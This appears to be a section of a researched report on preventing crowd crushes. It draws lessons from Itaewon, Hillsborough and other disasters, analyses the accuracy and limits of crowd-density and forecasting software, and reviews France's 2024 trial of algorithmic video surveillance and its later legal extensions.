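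Closing an entrance is the obvious first step, but the people outside need somewhere to stand. If 200 people a minute arrive at a closed gate, 2,000 will be waiting after ten minutes. At 2 people per square metre, they take up 1,000 square metres, five times the space in the earlier example. At the Love Parade, police tried to relieve the western entrance by sending visitors to the eastern one, where congestion also became critical. When staff closed both, the fences outside were at risk of giving way.

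One-way routes are easiest to set up before the crowd arrives. In Itaewon in 2022, separating people going up the alley from people coming down would have directly addressed the problem reported in the first call. By 9:07 p.m., when a caller asked for one-way traffic, officers would have had to work their way into an alley where people could no longer choose their direction. Seoul's 2026 plan therefore put guide lines and folding dividers in narrow alleys in advance.

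Trains can bring people into a district faster than its streets can absorb them. More than 43,000 people exited Itaewon Station in the four hours before the 2022 crush, an average of about 180 a minute. Police investigated a subway official for allegedly ignoring an instruction to consider having trains skip the station, according to The Korea Times' *Subway official booked for allegedly ignoring train no-stop order* (2022).

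On Halloween night in 2026, trains skipped the station from 11:47 p.m. until the last one at 11:59. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that the district also announced the closure of the station's entrances and asked people to use the two neighbouring stations. Skipping a station also prevents people from leaving by train. So close to midnight, some of those affected must have been trying to go home, and the measure may have kept them in the crowd for longer. It probably does more good early in the evening, when most passengers are arriving.

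Train operators can reverse the measure quickly. In 2025, they ran 34 trains through Myeongdong, another Seoul station, without stopping because of a protest. Normal service resumed after an hour, about five minutes after the removal of the protesters began, according to Financial News. But the measure is unpopular. *Who's Supposed to Get Off?* in The Asia Business Daily reported that in 2023, after public complaints, the South Korean government dropped a plan to have trains skip severely congested stations.

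Some measures don't need an alert, so they take no response time. In 2026 the district closed Itaewon's main road to cars at 6 p.m., so that pedestrians could use it before the crowd built up. In 2025 officials had waited to see how crowded it became before deciding at about 10:40 p.m., according to 김 (2026), in *"홍대 13만명·이태원 3만명 몰렸다"…핼러윈 밤 인파 집중에 지하철 무정차 통과*. Some alleys still became congested in 2026, but there was no major accident. One night is not enough evidence that the earlier closure was the reason.

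### How a relief measure led to the deaths at Hillsborough

The crush inside Hillsborough followed an attempt to relieve one outside. Almost 24,000 Liverpool supporters had to get in through 23 turnstiles, and by 2:45 p.m. people outside were being crushed, according to the IOPC's *Timeline of 15 April 1989*. A police superintendent outside made increasingly desperate radio requests to open the exit gates. At 2:52:37 a steward opened one of them, Gate C, and more than 2,000 people came in over the next few minutes.

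Most of them took the most visible route to the terraces, a tunnel with the word "STANDING" above it. It led to two central pens that were already full or nearly full. The pens on either side had plenty of room, but the only other sign to the terraces was hard to see. By about 2:55, less than three minutes after the gate opened, the crush in the central pens had become much worse.

The IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C* explains that nobody had planned where the supporters should go once they were inside. The match commander had given an instruction to open the gates, but investigators could not establish whether the steward acted on it or for some other reason. The commander did not order the tunnel closed, and later said he had not considered that people might go down it. Officers inside who knew the ground saw at once where the crowd would head. One sergeant said that, with notice,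 he could have considered having the tunnel closed.

The IOPC's *Re-examining the opening of the exit gates* quotes the official inquiry after the disaster, which called the failure to cut off access through the tunnel to the central pens "a blunder of the first magnitude". But opening the gate itself may well have been necessary, since people outside were in danger too, and the side pens could have held at least some of them.

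An alert from the central pens after the gate opened would almost certainly have come too late, because with a six-minute response it would have taken effect several minutes after the crush intensified. The order to close the tunnel had to go out before or together with the order to open the gate. To give both orders in time, the commander needed to know how full each pen was, as well as how bad things were outside. A system that shows only the place with the worst crowding leaves out information a commander needs before opening a gate.

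Opening a gate also works less well once people are wedged together. When officers opened the gate at the front of one pen, they expected people to surge out, but the pressure was so great that officers had to pull people out one by one. At Astroworld, too, people packed in near the stage had trouble getting out after the music stopped, and medics still had to make their way through the crowd, the television station WFAA reported.

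### Does warning a crowd cause panic?

Commanders sometimes hesitate to stop an event or tell people about a danger because they fear the reaction. Houston's police chief defended the delay at Astroworld by saying the police had to worry about riots, since more than 50,000 people were there and many were young, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

Research on how people behave in disasters gives little support to the idea that crowds panic easily. In witness statements from the Love Parade, Sieben and Seyfried found that people mentioned helping others more often than any other behaviour. Witnesses described intense fear but rejected the idea of mass panic. Some people did try to reach the few visible ways out at the expense of others. Sieben and Seyfried also cite studies of the 2005 London bombings, the attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, the sinking of the cruise ship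 Costa Concordia and a deadly crush at a 1979 concert by The Who, which found that people mostly helped one another, even strangers, though some competed.

This evidence is limited, partly because survivors talking to the police may prefer to remember the help they gave. More importantly, these people were already in danger, so the studies are weak evidence of how a crowd that doesn't yet feel threatened would react to a loudspeaker warning. Crowds do sometimes run, as in Minsk in 1999, when a thunderstorm sent people rushing from an outdoor music festival to a metro station. Sieben and Seyfried note that a mere rumour of danger can also set off a rush.

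A warning can do harm even when people respond to it rationally. Someone who hears that a structure is collapsing, as visitors did at Chorbagan, has good reason to leave by the nearest exit, and so does everyone else. The Love Parade crowd had a similar problem without any announcement. Many people pushed towards a narrow staircase because it was one of the few ways out they could see. According to an expert report by Keith Still, which Helbing and Mukerji summarize, this pressure eventually triggered the disaster. A message about a better route might have reduced the pressure.

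What a message asks people to do therefore matters more than whether it frightens them, and they have to be able to do it. Officers at Hillsborough told supporters at the fence to move back, but they couldn't because of the people behind them. It would have been more useful to ask people at the back of the crowd to stop moving forward, because they still had a choice. The same was true at Itaewon, where a survivor told the 2026 hearing that nobody had been shoving on purpose. The people at the top of the alley kept pushing for ten minutes because they didn't know that anyone had fallen.

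## How software measures and forecasts density

Monitoring software calculates density by dividing the number of people in a picture by the area of ground they are standing on. Both figures can be wrong, and forecasting adds further errors.

### From a picture to people per square metre

Some programs detect each person individually, by drawing a box around the body or putting a point on the head. This works well when people stand apart. In a packed crowd, people hide one another's bodies, so programs that detect heads usually work better, especially when the camera is high up.

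Other programs predict a density map. To build such a program, developers collect pictures in which someone has put a dot on every head. They blur each dot into a small patch whose values add up to 1, and train a neural network to produce these patches from the picture alone. The program then adds up the values in any part of the picture to get the number of people there, so a head on the edge of that part might add only 0.7.

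A density map usually gives people per pixel, not per square metre. Liu, Lis and colleagues (2018) show the difference in *Geometric and Physical Constraints for Drone-Based Head Plane Crowd Density Estimation* with a photograph of Piazza San Marco in Venice. Two groups stand about equally close together, but the group farther from the camera takes up fewer pixels, so the map shows a much higher density there.

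To correct for distance, the program needs a homography, a formula that converts a position in the picture into a position on a flat surface. Liu and colleagues calculated theirs from white lines on the piazza and, for drone footage, from the drone's altitude and camera angle. For a sloping alley like the one in Itaewon, the program would also need a model of the slope.

Heads are easier to see than feet, so Liu and colleagues mapped the crowd onto a flat surface at head height. Using the ground instead can cause a large error. If a camera is 6 metres up and people's heads are 1.6 metres above the ground, a program that treats the heads as points on the ground places each one at 6 ÷ (6 − 1.6) = 1.36 times its true distance from the foot of the camera pole. The crowd then appears to cover 1.36² = 1.86 times its true area, and a density of 6 people per square metre is measured as 3.2. From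 the 35-metre pole at Mina, the same mistake would give 5.5.

### How an error in area changes the density

Suppose 180 people fill the earlier passage, which is 3 metres wide and 10 metres long. The true density is 6 people per square metre. If whoever set up the camera got the lengths wrong, the program reports something else:

| Error in both lengths | Area used (m²) | Density reported |
|---|---|---|
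| 10% too short | 24.3 | 7.4 |
| None | 30 | 6.0 |
| 10% too long | 36.3 | 5.0 |
| 20% too long | 43.2 | 4.2 |

If measured lengths are 10% too long, a true density of 6 is calculated as 4.96, so an alert set at 5 would not sound. If they are 10% too short, the alert would sound at a true density of only 4.1.

Counting errors add to this. A program that misses a fifth of the people and uses lengths 10% too long would report a density of 4 instead of 6. Obstacles also reduce the space people can use, as they did on the ramp at the Love Parade. If a food stand takes up 6 of the 30 square metres, the 180 people share 24, at a real density of 7.5.

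### Counting accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report a program's mean absolute error, the average difference between its count and the true number of people in a picture. *A Systematic Review on Crowd Density Estimation Using Deep Learning Techniques* (Aloufi and Syed, 2026) covers 20 studies, half of which used a collection of pictures called ShanghaiTech. On the more crowded part of that collection, the best programs of 2025 were off by about 48 people, according to *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026). The test pictures in that part show 433 people on average, so the error is about 11%. On the other part, which shows street scenes with an average of 124 people, the lowest error was 5.5 people, or about 4%.

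Progress since then has been uneven. The program in *DCA-MoE* (August 2026) had an error of 32.2 people on another benchmark, compared with 36.6 for an earlier program, but it did worse than the earlier program on both parts of ShanghaiTech.

Cameras at events often produce poorer pictures than those in the benchmarks. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested 26 programs on pictures degraded in 23 ways. Blurring the distant part of the scene almost doubled the error on average, and haze and image noise each raised it by more than 80%. The programs that did best on clean pictures did not always do best on degraded ones. The degradation was simulated, so real smoke or a wet lens might raise the error by more or less.

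Counting errors can be even larger when software is moved to a new place. *Parameter-Efficient Domain Adaption for CSI Crowd-Counting via Self-Supervised Learning with Adapter Modules* (2026), a paper on counting people with Wi-Fi signals, notes that a leading camera program's error can rise by 200 to 300% when it moves from the ShanghaiTech image collection to another. Some of that increase may reflect larger crowds in the new pictures.

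Programs can also count people who aren't there. Farazi and colleagues ran P2PNet, which counts people by marking their heads, on 35 pictures with nobody in them. It reported zero for only three, and in another it counted 2,334 people. They used a version trained on the ShanghaiTech dataset, and an organiser who downloads a ready-made program might use a similar one.

### Why a good average can hide the densest patch

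A program can get the total right while putting people in the wrong places. In the passage from the first alert example, 48 people stood in the 6 square metres nearest the gate and 72 in the other 24 square metres. A program that counts 30 near the gate and 90 elsewhere has a counting error of zero, but it reports a density of 5 people per square metre near the gate instead of 8.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on drone footage of a university campus, one older program's totals were off by an average of 23.5 people and another's by 50.1, but the first program was worse at showing where people were.

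Averaging over many pictures hides a different problem. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose programs on videos of the Hajj without training them on such footage. The table gives the average error in people per frame. The overall average leaves out the last column, which comes from a single video.

| Program | Overall | Under 100 people | 100–300 | 300–1,000 | About 1,700 |
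|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3Count, which outlines each person | 70 | 16 | 62 | 308 | 1,698 |
| YOLO-World, which draws boxes | 92 | 30 | 100 | 305 | 1,699 |
| APGCC, which marks heads | 153 | 136 | 184 | 115 | 392 |

SAM3Count had the best overall average, but it reported almost nobody when about 1,700 people were in view. APGCC had the worst average, though it was by far the most accurate on the fullest frames. Over the eight less crowded videos, it reported about twice as many people as there were.

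SAM3Count also tended to give lower counts for frames with more people (correlation −0.89). The frames came from different videos, so this doesn't prove that its count would fall as a single crowd grew. If the count did fall, the crowd would appear to an operator to be thinning out when it was getting denser.

The columns show people per frame, not per square metre, and the annotators left out anyone they couldn't see clearly. Training on local footage would probably help all three programs. Even so, an organiser should ask for the error on the most crowded pictures from their own cameras, separately for each part of the view.

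### Cameras, drones, lidar and phones

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so the software doesn't have to infer the size of the ground from a picture. Lidar also works in the dark. The software still has to separate people who are pressed together.

| Source | Spatial detail | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | Single heads nearby, less detail farther away | Usually under a second, plus any averaging | People behind others or behind obstacles; darkness, haze and glare |
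| Drone | Single heads over a wide area, if it flies low enough | As for a camera, once it is in the air | Anything under a roof; gaps for battery changes and bad weather |
| Lidar | Positions in three dimensions, often to within centimetres | Usually under a second | People behind those nearest the sensor; heavy rain and fog |
| Mobile-phone data | A block of streets | Minutes | Differences within the block; people without phones |

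The roof of the covered passage at Chorbagan would have hidden the people inside from a drone. A camera or lidar sensor on the ceiling is better than a drone for a place like that.

Phone data covers a whole city without new equipment, but only coarsely. After the Itaewon crush, the South Korean government built a system that uses mobile network data. According to a case study from Apolitical, a website for public servants, the system collects data every five minutes for cells of 50 by 50 metres and sends alerts when the risk reaches the third of five levels.

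Suppose one of these cells contains an alley 4 metres wide and 40 metres long, with 8 people per square metre, and 640 square metres of wider streets with 1 person per square metre. The cell then has 1,920 people on 800 square metres of street, an average of 2.4 per square metre. A commander who saw only that average would have no reason to send anyone to the alley. People in bars and flats may also raise the count. The delay matters too, because density in the earlier example of a filling space would rise by 3 people per square metre between two readings. Phone data is better for noticing that a district is getting busy, so that staff know which cameras to watch.

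### Forecasting the next few minutes

The simplest forecast uses counts of people arriving and leaving, as in the earlier example of a filling space, where the density started at 3 and rose by exactly 0.6 a minute. If the program uses a rate of 0.6 but the true rate could be from 0.4 to 0.8, the density in two minutes will be between 3.8 and 4.6, which is precise enough to act on. In five minutes it will be between 5 and 7, and in ten between 7 and 11. A steady error like this grows in proportion to the horizon, the time from now to the moment being forecast. Random ups and downs partly cancel out, so the error they cause grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the horizon. A longer horizon also leaves more time for events that can't be predicted from the counts, such as a downpour or a blocked exit.

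Programs can also use entry and exit counts to track how many people are inside, but small errors build up. If 200 people arrive each minute and the counter misses 5% of them, the total is 600 too low after an hour. In a space of 200 square metres, the density estimate is then too low by 3 people per square metre. Staff need to correct the total regularly with a direct count.

A simulation starts from the measured crowd, gives each virtual person a destination and rules for walking and avoiding others, and runs ahead of real time. Staff can use it to compare measures, such as closing a virtual gate to see where the queue would go. But they have to guess where people are heading, and a wrong guess can make the simulation predict a jam in the wrong street.

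Machine learning can replace a detailed crowd simulation with a simpler model trained on its output. *Next Generation Equation-Free Multiscale Modelling of Crowd Dynamics via Machine Learning* (2025) found that such a model was very accurate one step ahead. Over longer periods, errors accumulated because each prediction became the input for the next. The model got the crowd's overall movement right but slightly underestimated the highest densities, which matter most for safety.

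Time-series models forecast crowd counts from patterns in past counts. In *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, from Google and Amazon, on data from SAIL, a maritime festival that drew about 2.5 million people to Amsterdam in 2025. Eleven sensors counted people walking in each direction every 90 seconds. Neither model had trained on data from the festival. For each interval in the next hour, the models gave a range meant to contain the true count 80% of the time. At most sensors, the best version's forecasts ran for an average of 40 to 45 minutes before a count fell outside its range.

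That is much longer than the six-minute response in the earlier example, and the models ran on an ordinary laptop. But they forecast how many people would pass a sensor rather than how dense the crowd would be. The best version also did less well in just the kind of case where a commander would want a warning, a route that was quiet until a peak on the last day. The ranges there held for about 33 minutes.

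### The drone alarm that gave 4.4 seconds' warning

In *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (August 2026), AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie tested whether drone video alone could give such a warning, with the 2034 football World Cup in Saudi Arabia in mind. Their program predicts a density map for each frame and estimates how the crowd is moving, then uses both to calculate how many people are crossing the edge of an area. If more keep entering than leaving, it raises an alert, ideally before the area is full.

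They used footage that Wen, Du and colleagues collected over streets, campuses, parks and squares in four Chinese cities for *Detection, Tracking, and Counting Meets Drones in Crowds* (2021). Each frame shows 25 to 455 people.

The first difficulty was that a counting program trained in one place miscounts in another, and nobody has true counts during a live event to correct it. The researchers therefore had the program adjust itself to the new footage without true counts. In the most crowded third of the frames, it missed 195 people on average before the adjustment and 98 afterwards. No frame showed more than 455 people, so the program was still missing over a fifth of them on average.

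The researchers hoped to catch such errors with a rule that any change in an area's count must come from people crossing its edge. But the rule doesn't catch the error when a program misses the same share of people everywhere. If 10 people join a group of 100, a program that misses half the people counts 5 joining 50 to make 55, which satisfies the rule. In four tests, applying the rule changed the average error by less than 0.3 people.

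The researchers also tried to make the program detect changed conditions by comparing statistics from new and clean footage. The check classified motion blur and heavy image compression as normal, although they raised the error from 37 people to about 90. Operators could not have relied on it to know when to distrust the count.

Two of the six scenes used to test the alarm contained danger episodes. In one, the program flagged every danger frame, 4.4 seconds ahead on average, but its precision was 0.23, so more than three in four of the frames it flagged were not dangerous. In the other, the detailed results show no alert, although the paper's abstract suggests that the alarm responded to both episodes. Two episodes are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

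The precision score may understate how useful the alerts were, because frame-by-frame scoring penalises early alerts. Suppose an alert starts 4.4 seconds before a 1.3-second danger episode and stays on until the episode ends. An operator would call it one good alert, but only 1.3 of its 5.7 seconds count as correct, which alone would give a precision of 0.23.

The short lead time is a more serious weakness. A control room that needs six minutes to respond would need about 80 times as much warning, and an operator might still be finding the right screen when the danger began. But the clips were only about 12 seconds long, so the alarm could not have given minutes of warning, and the study can't show how early the method would work on continuous footage.

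It also can't show that the method detects the conditions for a crowd crush. The researchers had no scale for converting pixels to metres, so they couldn't give the density in either episode. They recommend using the program only to rank scenes for operators to look at, and withholding automatic alarms until someone has calibrated it. That is sensible, but the program missed one of the two episodes, so its rankings could also draw operators' attention away from the right screen.

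### Drishti, a design that also sends guards

Some designs direct guards instead of only warning operators. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that detects people in video from fixed cameras and drones, maps them to the ground, removes duplicates where views overlap and calculates the density of each zone. It then forecasts congestion five minutes ahead and sends guards to the zones that seem to need them most. The guards get their instructions by phone, without waiting for a commander.

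The paper reports deployments at the Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu pilgrimage, and at a victory parade for the cricket team Royal Challengers Bengaluru. The evidence differs from one part of the system to another:

| Part | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Density in each zone | Tested against manual counts: average error of 3.2 people per m² |
| Detection of unusual densities | Tested against experts' incident logs: precision 89%, recall 93% |
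| Five-minute forecast | Tested on data held back from training: average error of 8.3% |
| Sending guards | Timed: 2.3 minutes on average, against 7.4 with manual coordination |
| Directing the crowd by loudspeaker | Part of the design, with no results |
| Control-room screens | Working prototype, with no test of how well operators used it |

During a surge at the parade, densities ranged from 4.6 to 8.9 people per square metre, and the paper reports an average error of 3.5 for the camera-based estimates. A program that always reported 6.75 would never have been off by more than 2.15. Either the estimates were useless or the paper gives the error in the wrong unit.

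This also casts doubt on the forecast. An error of 8.3% would be impressive if measured against manual counts, but if the researchers measured it against the system's own later readings, it shows only that the system could predict its own output.

The rule for unusual densities can also miss a gradual buildup. It compares the current density with the average over the last 30 minutes and reacts when the difference exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, a measure of how much the density has varied. If the density climbs steadily from 3 to 6 over those 30 minutes, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a density of 6 is only 1.7 standard deviations above average and the rule doesn't react. The same is true of any steady climb that lasts the full 30 minutes, however steep. The rule can detect a sudden surge, but only the forecast, which has its own threshold, could detect a place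 filling gradually.

The deployment times are more believable, though the comparison is weak. The manual figures come at least partly from earlier Kumbh Melas, when conditions may have differed. The reported time saving is 34% in the abstract but 69% in the results section, a difference the researchers attribute to later improvements. They didn't test whether sending the guards reduced crowd density.

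The manual average of 7.4 minutes is longer than the six minutes that the earlier example allowed for the whole response. Drishti typically took about a tenth of a second to turn a video frame into an alert, so faster computing would save almost no time. Even with automatic instructions, the guards needed more than two minutes to arrive.

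## What deployed systems have done in France, India and Seoul

Drishti's developers evaluated their own system. France arranged a more independent test when it allowed similar software at the 2024 Olympics. A committee, the Comité d'évaluation, studied the results and published them in January 2025 in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*. The committee had an independent chair, but the organisations using the software also sat on it and supplied most of the statistics.

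### The French trial of 2024

A French law of May 2023 let police forces and transport operators run software on live security-camera video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, and on the routes leading to them. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including excessive density, crowd movements, people entering closed areas, abandoned objects and people on the ground after a fall. The law banned facial recognition, and no one could base a decision about an individual on an alert alone.

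The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at about 30 events, in some 70 places and on about 800 cameras, at a total cost of around €0.9 million. Cannes used a program from Videtics, and the other three used one from Wintics.

Before each event, staff chose the cameras, drew the area to watch on each picture and set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre. The programs didn't learn from the footage during the trial, so any improvement from one event to the next came from better settings, better camera positions or more experienced staff.

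### Nine in ten density alerts were correct

These are the committee's figures for density alerts:

| User and event | Alerts | Correct | False | Precision | What came of the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 42 | 90% | Some led the control room to act, but no officers went out |
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 41 | 88% | One judged operationally relevant |
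| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | No staff sent |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | – | – | – | – |

The Paris police kept no statistics for the Olympics themselves, saying that officers were not yet used to the software. One officer told the committee that it was perhaps the future, but not the present. The police had trained fewer than ten operators by the time of the Games.

A precision of about 90% is far better than the 20% in the earlier invented example, and it suggests that operators could usually trust a density alert. SNCF's perfect score adds little evidence, because a program that was right only 55% of the time would still get five in a row right about one time in 20.

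A correct alert meant only that the crowd had passed the threshold. The committee's example of a typical setting is more than 10 people at more than 5 per square metre. Eleven people at that density take up about two square metres, so a tight group around a ticket machine could correctly set off the alert with nobody in danger.

The counts are also of alerts, not crowds. RATP had its system wait at least 30 seconds before repeating an alert for the same area, so a group that stood in front of one camera for ten minutes could produce about 20 correct alerts. The 305 correct alerts may therefore come from far fewer crowds. Counting alerts would make the software look better than it was if it did well on a few long-lasting crowds and badly on many short ones.

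Each organisation also decided for itself what counted as correct, and the figures don't always add up. SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts at the Olympics were correct. But its totals for all six events in its operational phase include only 660 correct alerts about people entering closed areas. Even if all of those came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct alerts about objects and the five about density would bring the share to only 78%. This small discrepancy is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points between users.

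The software sometimes miscounted people who stood very close together, as they do in a crush, particularly on the Paris police's cameras, which were mounted high up. It also had trouble when cameras were too close to the crowd to show whole bodies. It worked better in enclosed or partly enclosed spaces, such as metro corridors, than in the open. That is mildly encouraging for places like the covered passage at Chorbagan, although a metro corridor usually has better lighting and a permanent camera.

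### Correct alerts that called for no action

An irrelevant alert is technically correct but calls for no action. The Comité d'évaluation called such alerts "operational" false positives, as opposed to technical ones, where the software made a mistake. Its standard example is a maintenance worker on the railway tracks. The software correctly reports a person on the tracks, but he is meant to be there.

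The transport operators' figures for the Olympics show how different precision and relevance can be:

| User and type of alert | Alerts | Correct | Relevant | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, density | 346 | 305 | 1 | 0.3% |
| RATP, people in closed areas | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 | 0.7% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 2 | 1.0% |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 21 | 7.8% |

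Of RATP's three types of alert, density had the highest precision and the lowest share of relevant alerts. RATP and SNCF seem to have meant different things by "relevant", so SNCF's figure for objects isn't directly comparable. RATP's 14 relevant cases match the number of alerts that operators passed up to the security control post. SNCF asked whether an object was worth checking. Of its 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment.

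The police figures look better. The committee reports that 55 of the Paralympic alerts were of operational interest and led the control room to act. That number covers density, fires, crowd movements and people or vehicles going the wrong way. The last three categories produced only 30 alerts in total, so at least 25 of the 55 were about density. That means between 6% and 14% of the density alerts were useful to the police, compared with 0.3% at RATP.

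The difference probably comes more from definitions than from software, since both used the Wintics program. The action could have been as small as looking at another camera. The committee counted only one case in which the software led the Paris police to intervene on the ground, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue. None of the four users had to intervene because of a density alert.

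Even the number of interventions can be hard to establish. RATP told the committee that the trial had produced 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts. But the committee reported that operators passed 62 cases to the control post for further checks, and that staff went out in some of them.

The alerts had low relevance partly because the Games had an extraordinary number of police officers, security staff and volunteers. An alert about a crowded station entrance added little to what the control room knew if six officers were already standing there. The committee argued that staff on the spot would have reacted to an abnormal density without the software, since crowds tend to form where staff already are.

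That may be right for the Paris Games, but it is a risky assumption elsewhere. A constable a few metres from the crush at Hillsborough said he noticed no overcrowding. People at ground level see the front row of a crowd much better than the tenth, so a camera above them could be useful.

The software helped more at sites with few staff. At Vaires-sur-Marne it monitored a large closed area on an uninhabited island, where the police had no permanent patrols but could send officers on bicycles and use drones to check an alert. Branches, animals and insects caused many false alarms, yet this was one of the few sites where the committee saw a real operational benefit.

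SNCF chose not to use the software near the Stade de France, where there were plenty of officers, or in stations where nobody could have reached the scene in time. The second choice follows from the response times discussed earlier, but it also means the trial left out some of the places where a crowd would have had the least help.

The transport operators found density alerts useful because they could show that passengers were backing up behind a broken ticket-validating machine or an obstruction. SNCF thought the security benefit was minor but saw potential for managing passenger flows. The committee classed these cases as service disruptions rather than dangers to people, and the law justified using the software only to detect such dangers. But many crushes also begin with a blocked passage. Even when an alert is irrelevant to a security officer, it might be useful to a station manager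 who can repair the machine before more trains arrive.

### One alarm every 28 seconds at Cannes

The figures from Cannes are much worse. At the film festival in May 2024, the Videtics program raised 37,194 alarms of all types. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required an officer to check in person.

The festival lasted 12 days and the city monitored the alarms around the clock, so an alarm came about every 28 seconds on average. One municipal police officer was on duty per shift. The officers left 11,555 alarms unprocessed, nearly a third of the total, and any real emergency among them would have had to be detected some other way.

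None of the alarms was about density, either because the crowd never passed the threshold of 5 people per square metre or because the program didn't register it. Only the functions that detected people entering closed areas or moving in the wrong direction worked properly, and the people in the closed areas were the festival's own security guards. The gun detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying.

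This is still relevant to crowd safety because an operator can attend to only so much at once. A density alert would have joined a queue of thousands of alarms about something else, so even a density program with 90% precision could be of little use in that room. Anyone buying such a system should therefore ask how many alarms of every kind each operator will receive in an hour.

Cannes got better results at three later events, after the city chose more suitable cameras, the company adjusted the program and staff raised the alarm thresholds. The officers, who had been discouraged in May, were satisfied by December. But mistakes continued. At a marathon, the program had the permitted direction of travel backwards, and the company couldn't fix it before the race ended. Only one alert across the four events sent officers to the scene. It came at the Christmas market, where someone was carrying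 a blunt katana he had won at a stall.

Having fewer alarms clearly made the work more bearable. It's harder to say whether it made anyone safer, because raising a threshold also removes some correct alarms, and the city didn't measure how many.

### What the French counts leave out

The largest gap in the evaluation concerns missed events. To find them, people have to watch the same video as the software and note what it failed to report. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for this, at least on a sample, but the users did it only occasionally, citing a lack of time and staff.

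Precision does not measure how many cases the software missed. The Paris police had 359 correct density alerts at the Paralympics. Everything in the table is consistent with the software having missed 40 other cases, which would make its recall 90%, or 3,000, which would make it 11%.

SNCF reviewed the incident reports from its command post and found no incident that its configured cameras should have detected but missed. This is some evidence that the software missed little, but the reports cover only incidents that someone noticed. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had entered the closed area. When the committee asked whether there had been others, the police checked and found none. The software had therefore detected every patrol, but a patrol on an empty riverbank is much easier to detect than a dangerous density in a crowd.

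The users had also set the thresholds high to avoid disturbing operators, and the committee describes density alerts as rare for this reason. That description fits SNCF's five alerts better than the police's 401, which come to about 33 a day across 12 sites. High thresholds are sensible when there are few operators, but they make the precision figures look better, because borderline cases cause many of the errors and a high threshold keeps some of them out of the count.

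The settings for detecting crowd movements were so strict that the software produced very few alerts. RATP set the required speed so high that it received none during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF and the Paris police received two each. The software could also mistake people calmly walking in the same direction for a crowd movement. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether software can detect the waves and turbulence seen at Mina.

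The French tests provide somewhat more evidence on falls, and the results were poor. The Paris police tried the fall-detection function but dropped it before the operational phase because it reacted to any object of about the right size. In Cannes, the program mistook the pavement for a person. These tests took place in ordinary streets, where a person on the ground is in plain view. Detection would be harder in a packed crowd, where the people standing around the victim would obstruct the view.

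On 30 July 2024, during the Olympics, Gare de Lyon, one of the main railway stations in Paris, had crowding problems, but SNCF received no density alert. When SNCF checked why, it found that none of the cameras it had set up for density had a view in which the software could have detected the crowding.

This is less surprising given that, during the Olympics, SNCF ran the software on only 316 of its 11,000 cameras in Paris-region stations, and the density function on only 50 views. Each additional camera required a licence fee and time to set up, so SNCF had to guess in advance where crowds would form.

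Gare de Lyon also shows that a system can have an excellent score and still fail to warn. Counting only events in view of a configured camera would exclude that day and leave SNCF's density alerts 100% correct. A station manager would reasonably call it a missed event. An operator who doesn't know which areas the software covers might even take the lack of an alert as a sign that the station was fine.

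Staff had set up many cameras on dry days, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made some functions so unreliable that they had to switch cameras off for a while. The software worked much less well at night, even with infrared. A knock or a maintenance job could shift a camera and leave the software monitoring the wrong piece of ground. These are ordinary problems, and people crowd into shelters when it rains, as they did at Chorbagan.

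### What France has decided since

French politicians drew different conclusions from these results. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a Senate report published in February, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. The two senators preferred to extend the trial, with more freedom for users to adjust the settings and a clearer method of evaluation. All four users of the software wanted to continue.

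The first attempt to extend the trial failed on procedural grounds. Parliament had added the extension to a transport security bill, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that the two were unrelated, according to *Contribution exterieure LQDN 2025 885 DC* (2025) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology. The trial had already expired on 31 March.

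A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until the end of 2027. Within three months parliament was debating another extension, in a broad security bill known as RIPOST. In *Amendement N°CL513*, the opposition deputies K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) proposed deleting the extension, arguing that there was no public or scientific documentation of the technology's effectiveness. Their claim is too strong for density alerts, since the committee had published the counts above, but it is fair for missed events.

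Their amendment passed, and the government then proposed another to restore the extension until 31 December 2030. The text of the government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, keeps the original purpose of preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, but adds events such as political summits. The RIPOST law was published in the official gazette after the Constitutional Council struck out some of its provisions, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026).

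According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the extension survived in article 50 of the law, which allows the software until 2030 and no longer limits it to events. Police can also use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior ministry decides which places qualify. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

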